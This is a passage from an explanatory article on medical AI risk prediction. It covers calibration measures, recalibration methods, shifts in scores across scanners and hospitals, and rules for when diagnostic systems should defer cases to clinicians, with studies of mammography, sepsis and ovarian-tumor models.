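where the outcome is 1 for a person with the disease and 0 for a person without it. Lower is better. The score is strictly proper, meaning that on average no other set of probabilities does as well as the true ones, so a developer can't expect to gain by shading them. A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the score into three parts:

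Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error and resolution are calculated by grouping people who receive the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the probability reported for a group and the share of that group with the disease. Resolution is the average squared difference between that share and the overall prevalence, so it is higher when the model better separates people with different risks. Uncertainty is prevalence × (1 − prevalence), which does not depend on the model.

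The running example illustrates the parts. In the last row, an overconfident AI flags the same women as before but tells them they have a 50% chance of cancer.

| What the AI reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| 12% if flagged, 0.06% if not | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| 50% if flagged, 0.06% if not | 0.0065 | 0.0006 | 0.0119 |

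The overconfident AI's Brier score is twice as bad as that of the program that ignores the scans. Yet at a 2% threshold, the overconfident AI would send the same women to biopsy as the calibrated AI, while the program that ignores the scans would send nobody. The exaggeration would do harm only at thresholds between 12% and 50%. The Brier score is good for checking probabilities, but it doesn't account for the action threshold, so a clinic choosing between products also needs to know their net benefit.

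Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error instead, which is the average gap between the reported probability and the observed share in each group, weighted by group size. The overconfident AI's error is only 1.7 percentage points, because 95% of women are in the unflagged group and their reported probability is accurate. The flagged women, who might have a needless biopsy, are too few to raise the error much, so it looks excellent despite the AI's overconfidence about them.

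The result also depends on how the analyst groups the women. Suppose 1,000 women get a prediction of 1% when their true risk is 3%, and another 1,000 get a prediction of 3% when their true risk is 1%. An analyst who puts all 2,000 in one group will find an average prediction of 2% and cancer in 2% of the women. The measured error is then zero, even though every woman got the wrong recommendation at a 2% threshold.

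### Correcting the probabilities

Gitau notes that deep neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident. Developers can often correct this without retraining the model. They fit a rule that converts the model's probabilities into more accurate ones, using patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data. The usual rules work with log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)].

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature, chosen to best fit the outcomes. A temperature of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%. With two possible outcomes, the method can only move all probabilities toward 50% or all of them away from it. That makes it a poor choice for screening, where nearly all true probabilities are tiny. The same temperature turns 1% into 9%, so a woman well below a 2% biopsy threshold would be sent for a biopsy.

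Logistic recalibration, which is similar to a method called Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

Here b changes the spread of the probabilities and a moves them all up or down. With b fixed at 1, the best value of a for ADNEX was 0.81, which turns 5% into about 11% and 10% into 20%. Clinicians often use a 10% threshold to decide on more extensive surgery, so the uncorrected model would have put some women with a true risk of 11% below it. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted both a and b, the calibration plot moved closer to the diagonal and every strictly proper measure improved. Simple accuracy got worse, so a team that selected models by accuracy would have rejected the better probabilities. The correction didn't change the ranking of patients, so it can't fix a model that discriminates poorly.

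Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts patients by score and fits a step function to their outcomes. If three equal-sized groups, in order of increasing score, have cancer rates of 1%, 5% and 3%, it merges the last two and gives both 4%. Because it assumes so little, it needs a lot of data, and 10,000 screened women provide only 60 cancers for placing the steps.

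None of these corrections is certain to work on other patients. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of five kidney disease models to almost zero on the original data. On patients from another source, the error rose by more than 0.67 for every model, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The second group was a demonstration set of only 100 patients with some measurements missing, so the size of the failure means little, but a good result on the original data still leaves calibration on other patients untested.

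### Why the most likely label is not enough

Many AI systems predict a diagnosis or an imaging category, and a doctor or another program then assesses how much danger the patient is in. Humpherys and Jones argue that this assessment goes wrong when the AI passes on only its most likely label. Their first example is a patient with chest discomfort. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
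|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease, such as reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 55.7 |

The leading diagnosis alone implies a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest. Weighting each possible cause's risk by its probability gives 5.6%, more than 50 times as high. Aortic dissection has only a 4% probability but accounts for over a third of that risk.

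In the second example, an AI reads a breast scan and gives a 70% probability that an expert radiologist would put it in BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign", and a 30% probability of category 4A. If 1% of category 3 findings and 6% of category 4A findings are cancer, the woman's risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. That is above the 2% ceiling for category 3, even though category 3 is the most likely label. The risk doesn't fall to 2% until the AI is 80% sure of category 3. Humpherys and Jones do not conclude that the radiologist should relabel the scan as 4A, and they point out that the margin is small. If the cancer rates within the categories were off by half a percentage point, the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 3%.

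Passing on only the label causes two errors. First, it discards information. Suppose two patients each have a 70% probability of the same mild condition, which carries a 1% risk. The remaining 30% is the probability of a condition with a 2% risk for the first patient, and of one with a 90% risk for the second. Their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%, yet both would get the same label, and adding a confidence score wouldn't distinguish them because it would be 70% for both.

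The other error is to attach the wrong risk to the label. The 0.1% figure comes from patients who actually have reflux. The patients the AI labels as having reflux include some with a missed dissection, so their death rate will be higher. A hospital can correct this by following up everyone who gets the label and using their death rate instead. But it still couldn't tell which of them were in most danger, because the label doesn't include that information.

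The weighted sum equals the patient's true risk if the probabilities of the causes are right for that patient and if, once the cause is known, nothing else in the patient's data affects the risk. The second condition, called rigidity, comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for reasoning with uncertain evidence. It can easily fail. For example, a patient with a dissection and collapsing blood pressure is in more danger than the average dissection patient, so the 50% in the table would be too low. When rigidity fails, the sum can be further from the truth than a well-chosen label, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

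Sometimes the label is all a doctor needs. Humpherys and Jones show that the label and the full distribution must lead to the same decision if

|label's risk − threshold| > (1 − label's probability) × largest difference in risk between the label and any alternative.

The right-hand side is the most that the discarded probabilities could change the risk. For the breast scan, this maximum is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. The label's 1% risk is one point below the 2% threshold, so the label alone can't show whether the woman's risk is below the threshold. If the AI were 90% sure of category 3, the maximum change would be half a point, and both methods would put her below the threshold. For the chest patient, the maximum is 24 points, so "reflux" alone can't rule out an emergency.

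Humpherys and Jones then apply the argument to health insurance. Suppose an insurer pays for a CT scan of the arteries when a patient's 30-day risk is at least 2%. The chest patient qualifies at 5.6%, but the insurer would refuse the scan under a rule based only on the diagnosis "reflux". It would also refuse under a rule that requires a serious cause to be more likely than not, since the three serious causes total 30%. If the insurer receives only the two harmless diagnoses and rescales their probabilities to total 100%, it calculates a risk of 0.1%. If it receives only the serious ones and rescales them, it calculates 18%. Reporting how much probability is missing from the list solves this problem. If the insurer has only the harmless diagnoses but knows that the missing 30% belongs to causes with risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%,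 which is enough to approve the scan.

The mathematics is sound, but invented cases can't show how often this matters in practice. Developers could find out fairly easily by counting how often the label and the weighted sum lead to different decisions, which requires no outcome data. Where outcome data are plentiful, as with biopsy results in breast screening, it may be simpler to train the AI to predict cancer directly, which avoids both the sum and the rigidity condition.

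### Moving the AI to a new population

A model's probabilities reflect how common the disease was where its developers trained it. Suppose the breast AI comes from a place where categories 3 and 4A occur in a ratio of 90 to 10, and a diagnostic clinic with a ratio of 60 to 40 starts using it. To correct a probability, multiply it by the new frequency of its category divided by the old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

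category 3: 0.70 × 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.47

category 4A: 0.30 × 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 1.20

Dividing both by their total of 1.67 gives 0.28 and 0.72. The same scan that was "probably benign" is now most likely a 4A, and the woman's cancer risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%.

The correction also works for the running example. A flagged woman has a 12% chance of cancer when the prevalence is 0.6%. At a clinic where the prevalence is 5%, the corrected figure is 54%, exactly the positive predictive value found earlier by counting cases. Without the correction, the AI would tell flagged women at this clinic that their chance was only 12%.

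The formula assumes that each category looks the same on scans in both places. If the clinic's cancers are larger or its scanner is different, adjusting the prevalence won't be enough. Doctors might also correct for prevalence twice. They routinely combine a test result with their own estimate of how likely the disease was beforehand, but they often adopt a specialist's conclusion as it stands. Humpherys and Jones observe that an AI's output could be either kind of evidence and that the display rarely makes clear which. A doctor who adjusts for local prevalence when the software already has will overstate the risk.

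### How deployed systems perform

Some products don't report a probability. The breast cancer model Mirai produces "non-normalized risk scores", according to *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, so one hospital used 114,229 of its own past mammograms to decide which scores to treat as high. Other products give a score from 0 to 100 that looks like a percentage but isn't one.

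The same AI score can mean different things on different scanners. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of scanner. The median score was 10 on Siemens, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, although radiologists had found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips scanners than on the others. With a single cutoff of 23, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips scans, but only 4 of the 82 on the other two. The best cutoffs were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Blum and colleagues chose these with Youden's index rather than an action threshold, so clinics shouldn't copy them, but the gap between scanners is large by any method.

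The score needed to catch a given share of cases also differs between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied software from the US medical records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the health systems needed cutoffs of 14, 29, 35 and 37. With those cutoffs, a patient who scored 30 would have set off an alert in only two of the four.

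Calibration can also fail over time, as Kelly and colleagues found when they installed Google's AI at two London screening services in 2023. The AI ran without affecting anyone's care. With a cutoff based on data from 2016, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its area under the curve was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so a check of discrimination alone would have missed the problem. The team noticed it within about two weeks because they were monitoring recall rates. After they raised the cutoff, the AI would still have recalled 6.7% and 10% of women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme UK case, in which the vendor's cutoff led to a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%, but an upgrade to the mammography software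 then roughly tripled it.

These mammography and sepsis studies mostly show that scores and cutoffs don't transfer, which is indirect evidence about probabilities. Direct evidence shows similar but less dramatic problems. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes seven models of acute kidney injury whose discrimination held steady for nine years while their calibration worsened. A UK heart disease model in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) increasingly overstated risk as the disease became less common, though the error was "not large". Some models do well. For example, BOADICEA, which predicts breast cancer risk, had a nearly ideal spread of probabilities in the test data of *Incorporating Continuous Mammographic Density Into the BOADICEA Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model*.

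A model that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular group. In one study cited by *A systematic review and quality assessment of individualised breast cancer risk prediction models*, a model for Hispanic women in the US predicted 7% fewer breast cancers than occurred among US-born women but 52% more among foreign-born women. At that rate, a foreign-born woman whose true risk was 2% would be told about 3%. Kelly and colleagues found no worrying differences in calibration between groups for Google's AI, although it somewhat overstated suspicion for Asian women and for women in their fifties, mostly at cutoffs higher than the screening services used.

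Many researchers never check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) cites a review of models for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, in which nearly all the models had published discrimination figures but fewer than half had been assessed for calibration at all. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and compared the tools' discrimination, but did not collect calibration results. A hospital that reads such a review can learn how well a tool ranks patients by risk, but not whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk go on to have the predicted outcome.

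A clinic should therefore check calibration on its own patients before using an AI's probabilities, and again whenever the scanner, software or patient population changes. This is slow in screening because cancers are rare. The two London services together found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, too few for a precise calibration plot. A clinic can spot a problem sooner by tracking the AI's recall rate, especially if it compares that rate with the human readers' rate for the same women. If the AI's rate doubles and theirs doesn't, a change in the patients probably isn't the cause.

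### What more data can and cannot fix

Even a well-calibrated 12% can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, or from whatever the AI's inputs don't reveal. For example, two women can have identical scans even though only one has cancer. More training data won't reduce this uncertainty, though a different test might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the best possible model. Better data or methods can reduce it, but adding more patients of the same kind removes only part of it.

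Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large that part is. They trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumor was malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models came from 594 reasonable modeling approaches, each trained on 100 random samples of patients. The approaches differed in the algorithm, the handling of missing data, the definition of tumor size, and whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. The researchers then repeated the experiment with larger samples, using synthetic patients modeled on real ones.

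When only the random sample varied, the range that contained 95% of the estimates for a patient averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the methods and hospitals varied as well, the range was 46 points with 400 patients and still 39 points with 10,000. For one patient, it covered almost the entire scale from 0% to 100%. At a 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to operate. Yet the average area under the curve was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so the usual performance figures did not reveal the disagreement.

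The ranges are this wide partly because 37% of the tumors were malignant. In screening, where most risks are below 1%, they would be narrower, although a small shift can still move a woman across a 2% threshold. Barreñada and colleagues think such models can still be useful despite their findings. A model with a positive net benefit improves decisions on average, even if an equally good model would have led to different treatment for some patients. But a standard confidence interval covers only sampling error, so with 10,000 training patients it would show an uncertainty of about 4 points when the real figure was nearer 40.

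A single confidence score doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Suppose an AI gives two women a 12% chance of cancer. It has seen thousands of scans like the first woman's, and 12% of those women had cancer. The second woman's scan comes from a new type of scanner, and equally good models give estimates from 1% to 40%. If the only choice were between a biopsy today and nothing, and 12% were the best estimate for both women, the threshold calculation would give the same answer for each. But they need different next steps. A second AI would probably give the first woman much the same figure, so refining her estimate would take another kind of test, such as an ultrasound. For the second woman, a radiologist who knows the new scanner might reasonably conclude that her risk is 1% and that she doesn't need a biopsy.

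## When should the system abstain?

An AI that hands the second woman's scan to that radiologist is deferring. It has to defer some cases so that someone can catch its worst errors, but the clinic would gain nothing from the software if it deferred them all. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out which cases a classifier should refuse to answer by comparing the expected losses from each choice, the same kind of comparison that gives the action threshold.

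### A third option

To apply Chow's rule, work out the expected cost of each option and choose the lowest. Let a needless biopsy cost 1 unit and a missed cancer 49, the ratio behind a 2% action threshold, and suppose that handing a case to a radiologist costs 0.5. If p is the probability of cancer, then

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × 1

expected cost of dismissing = p × 49

expected cost of deferring = 0.5.

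The system should defer when p is between about 1% and 50%. Below that range, dismissing has a lower expected loss than deferring because 49 × p is less than 0.5. Above it, flagging has a lower expected loss than deferring because 1 − p is less than 0.5.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of flagging | Cost of dismissing | Cost of deferring | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 | Dismiss |
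| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 12% | 0.88 | 5.88 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.40 | 29.40 | 0.50 | Flag |

In the running example, the AI would dismiss the 9,548 women at 0.06%, defer the 452 women at 12%, and send nobody straight to biopsy. The deferral zone shrinks as the loss from deferring rises. It disappears when that loss reaches 0.98, because at a 2% probability flagging and dismissing each have an expected loss of 0.98. If the loss from deferring were only 0.1, the system would dismiss below 0.2% and flag above 90%.

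When both errors carry a penalty of 1, the rule simplifies to answering only if the most likely label has a probability of at least 1 minus the penalty for deferring. Many AI systems abstain roughly this way, deferring on the cases with probabilities closest to 50%. This works poorly for cancer screening. A woman with a 3% chance of cancer is 97% likely to be healthy, so the system would label her healthy without deferring, even though her risk is above the biopsy threshold.

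Like the action threshold, the rule needs calibrated probabilities. Tang and Chen (2026) note in *OmniMed-Jev* that Chow's rule and its successors take the probability as given.

### Counting the other person's mistakes

A fixed cost of 0.5 treats the radiologist as infallible. Suppose instead that reading the scan costs 0.5 and that the radiologist raises no false alarms but misses one cancer in ten. Deferring then costs 0.5 + p × 0.1 × 49. The lower limit of the deferral zone hardly moves, from 1.0% to 1.1%, but the upper limit falls from 50% to about 8.5%. For a woman at 12%, deferring now costs 1.09 and flagging 0.88, so she should go straight to biopsy. The full formula is

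cost of deferring = cost of the person's time + p × person's miss rate × 49 + (1 − p) × person's false-alarm rate × 1.

The error rates in this formula should come from the cases the AI hands over, which may be harder than average. These rates also depend on what the person knows that the AI doesn't, so deferring is worth more for the woman scanned on the new machine than for the other woman with a 12% risk. A clinic that ignores these errors will defer too much. Tang and Chen cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues as evidence that deferral shifts errors instead of removing them.

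### Learning whom to trust

If a hospital has records of what the AI and its clinicians each concluded about past patients, a developer can estimate where each tends to be wrong. This approach is called learning to defer. *MPD²-Router* (2026) traces it to Madras and colleagues (2018) and credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with giving it a rigorous mathematical basis. Their method trains the AI with "defer" as an extra label that has its own penalty.

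The best-known medical version is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. A preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describes how it works. CoDoC doesn't change the diagnostic AI, so it can work with a commercial product that the hospital isn't allowed to modify. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis. It then estimates, for every possible score, whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, with an adjustable weight for misses against false alarms. It defers to the clinicians wherever they have the advantage. Few cancers occur at any single score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores.

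Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that system, CoDoC found as many cancers with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI products. For the other two, they showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical". The radiologists' verdicts came from old records, so the tests couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that an AI had deferred the case to them.

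Later tests have been less encouraging. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five that defer when the AI's uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Both learned methods deferred the right images at first, but accuracy on the remaining images started to fall once one method deferred more than about 15% of cases and the other more than about 40%. Small changes in the cost setting also caused large jumps in the number of deferrals. One method had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly, which isn't what it was supposed to learn. That might be tolerable in a screening program, since a doctor would at least see those patients.

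Uncertainty cutoffs generally did better, though one popular method got worse the more it deferred. Wundram and Baumgartner saw no point in testing deferral on photographs from a camera missing from the training data, because the models classified those so badly.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports that researchers usually simulate the human readers. It instead uses real readings of 324 chest X-rays, pooling the radiologists into a single average reader. Standard learning to defer was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone and barely better than the radiologists alone (91.9%). Adding a third option, deferring and also showing the radiologist the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

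That gain is surprisingly large, because the best version chose between the options using only the finding in question and the AI's conclusion, without the X-ray. The dataset is also small, and accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally. But the result suggests that a deferral rule should decide what the radiologist sees as well as who makes the decision.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

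A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Lowering coverage should reduce the error rate on those answers, because the system abstains on the cases it is least sure about. Developers check this by plotting the error rate against coverage.

For a rare disease, the overall error rate can be misleading. An AI that told all 10,000 women in the running example that they were healthy would have 100% coverage and an error rate of 0.6%, but would miss every cancer. If it answered only for the 9,548 unflagged women, its coverage would be 95% and its error rate 0.06%, but it would still miss 10% of the cancers. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) therefore sets a separate limit on the error rate in each class and looks for the rule that abstains least within those limits. Suppose a clinic allows the AI to miss 10% of cancers and wrongly flag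 1% of healthy women. The AI in the example wrongly flags 4%, so it can't meet both limits if it must always answer, but it can if it defers the flagged women.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied selective answering to Dutch breast screening in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, a 2025 paper in *Radiology*. They used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. Their AI gives each mammogram a score for the probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a cutoff, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. Otherwise the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Entropy worked best as the measure of uncertainty. It is highest when the score for the most suspicious area is near the middle of the scale.

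Entropy by itself treats both kinds of error alike, but the researchers accounted for the difference when they set the cutoffs. On half the data, they looked for the pair of cutoffs that sent the fewest mammograms to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. They then tested that pair on the other half.

| | Two radiologists read everything | AI decides when confident |
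|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

These rates are per 1,000. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* gives them as percentages, which would mean the Dutch program recalls almost one woman in four.

In *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the uncertainty measure made a large difference. If the AI had read every mammogram alone, it would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers as the radiologists. A simpler scheme that ignored uncertainty and sent the highest-scoring mammograms to radiologists had to send them 91.1% of all mammograms to perform as well as double reading. The AI's area under the curve was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain.

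On the mammograms that the AI decided alone, its sensitivity was 85.4%, against 88.9% for two radiologists. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group contained fewer than 100 cancers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The AI confidently rated as normal one cancer that screening had found. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ, and one of the two radiologists had also rated it as normal. All the data came from one screening unit with one make of scanner. The study didn't measure reading time, which may be longer than average for the mammograms left to radiologists.

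Under this scheme, 19% of recalled women would be recalled without a radiologist seeing their scans. Verboom told RSNA that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. With the costs used above, Chow's rule gives a similar answer, since very few women in screening have a cancer risk above 50%. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, describes a prospective study that automated only the dismissals. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by almost as much.

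### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose an abstention cutoff with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a clinic wants the guarantee to hold for 90% of patients.

1. Set aside some patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data, say 999 of them.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the AI did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with cancer whom the AI gave a 70% chance of cancer scores 0.3.
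3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff, because 90% of 999 + 1 is 900. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis that would score 0.6 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 40%.

For a patient with a 12% chance of cancer, the system lists only "no cancer" and reports that answer. For a patient with a 55% chance, it lists both "cancer" and "no cancer", so it defers.

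The procedure guarantees that the list will include the true diagnosis for at least 90% of new patients. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor AI will defer more often. But it requires the new patients to come from the same population as the 999. A clinic that replaces its scanner loses the guarantee until it repeats the procedure with new patients.

The 90% is an average over all patients, not a guarantee for any one patient. A woman with an unusual scan may belong to a group for whom the list is right only half the time. The system's definite answers can also be correct less than 90% of the time. If half of all patients get a list with both diagnoses, which can't be wrong, then all the errors fall on the other half, and up to 20% of the definite answers could be wrong.

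A system can also meet an average guarantee while missing every case of a rare disease. If it lists only "no cancer" for all 10,000 women, it is right 99.4% of the time, which is enough for a 99% guarantee. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each diagnosis, using only patients who have it, so that the guarantee also covers women with cancer. But only 60 of the 10,000 screened women have cancer. With so few, a cutoff meant to cover 90% of cancers could by chance cover from about 82% to 96%.

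*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) compared rules for when to abstain in drug discovery, where an AI predicts which compounds are worth pursuing. A correct prediction earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 5, and abstaining lost 0.5 to account for a laboratory test. Over 1,000 decisions about compounds in the rarer class, an AI that never abstained scored −1,496. With a single conformal cutoff it scored −1,337, because it abstained on the wrong compounds. Using a separate cutoff for each class raised the score to +220. Separate cutoffs also scored higher at every other combination of penalties in the study, and their lead was larger when errors lost more points.

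### COMPOSER and the unfamiliar patient

Conformal methods can also test whether a patient resembles the ones an AI learned from. COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors would suspect it, does this every hour. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, explain the steps. COMPOSER takes 40 items from the patient's record, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age, and gives older measurements less weight. It condenses them into a shorter list of numbers and compares this with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates

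p-value = share of reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.

Here "unusual" means dissimilar to the rest of the set. If the p-value is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. If the patient fits either set, it calculates a risk of sepsis. The developers selected the reference examples by how complete the data were and how well the model had predicted them, and favored choices that caught more sepsis. Because this selection wasn't random, the textbook guarantee doesn't apply, and COMPOSER rejects far more than 5% of cases.

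Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, on records from 515,720 patients in two US health systems. It labeled 14–25% of patient-hours indeterminate. In intensive care, it did so for 25–28% of hours without sepsis and 12–14% of hours with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis were labeled indeterminate for the whole period in which COMPOSER should have caught it, so abstaining rarely prevented the model from flagging a case at all.

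In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, about 85% fewer than the 0.296 from an ordinary neural network. The whole reduction can't be attributed to abstention, because the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. The positive predictive value was almost the same for both (24.3% and 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in false alarms.

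Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what a clinician should do differently for an indeterminate patient than for one with a low score. If the clinician would do nothing differently, the label is no more useful than giving no output. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with too little data might get more blood tests. A hospital could also track the weekly share of indeterminate cases and retrain the model when that share rises.

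COMPOSER is one of the few sepsis models that researchers have tested for its effect on patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis who came to two San Diego emergency departments before the hospitals installed COMPOSER with 1,152 who came in the five months afterward. Nurses each received about 1.65 alerts per month, and more than half the time they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. After the installation, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in the hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model based on earlier trends. This is an estimated fall of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths.

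More than half of that effect depends on the statistical model. The actual death rate was 10.3% before COMPOSER and only 0.8 points lower afterward. The rest of the effect comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Both hospitals used the alert, so the study had no comparison group from the same months, and the staff may have paid more attention to sepsis because the project was new.

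The alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The definition the team used in 2021 depends partly on whether doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts these orders could bring milder cases into the count. The number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9, though that could be because the later period ran from December to April. Patients were about equally ill in both periods, so the alert probably had little effect on who was counted.

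The study provides little evidence about the value of abstaining. Nobody tested the same alert without its "indeterminate" label, and Boussina and colleagues didn't examine what happened to patients who never had sepsis. Fewer false alarms should help those patients most, by sparing them unnecessary antibiotics.

### Who gets no answer?

In Verboom and colleagues' study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Whether that is unfair depends on what happens after the AI defers. These women would still have two radiologists read their mammograms, the normal standard of care, while women the AI was sure about might have no radiologist read theirs. But if deferral meant a month's wait or another appointment, the delay would fall mostly on women with dense breasts, who already have more false alarms than others.

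A system is more dangerous when it fails to abstain on the people who need it to. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained AI models to detect 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The models deferred the cases with the highest entropy. For many conditions, this worsened performance on the remaining cases, when it should have improved it. For the best of the basic models, the area under the curve averaged 0.74 with no abstention and 0.71 across different levels of abstention.

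The researchers blame uneven calibration. That model's average calibration error was 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 points among those who didn't. For that model and two other designs, the higher the error was among patients with a condition, the less abstention helped.

The 49-point figure is easy to misread. It mainly reflects how low a risk the model gives to people who are sick, so even a perfectly calibrated model does badly on this measure when a disease is rare. In the running example, the calibrated AI gives 12% to most of the women with cancer and almost zero to the others with cancer, so its error for this group would be about 89 points.

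Abstention can fail when a condition is rare, because the patients whose predicted risk is closest to 50% are often the ones with the clearest signs of it. A system that defers the highest-entropy cases defers those patients first, and confidently dismisses the sick patients with low scores, whom it can't tell apart from healthy ones. Chow's rule would defer a patient at 5% if missed cases were weighted heavily enough relative to false alarms.

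Correcting the probabilities with temperature scaling did not change the area under the curve. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average area under the curve with abstention from 0.71 to 0.76, but the overall calibration error more than doubled, and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. These results come from past patients in one dataset, so other hospitals may see a different pattern. A hospital can check for the problem by counting how many times the AI confidently ruled out each condition in patients who had it.

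## How do the people who act on a finding respond to stated uncertainty?

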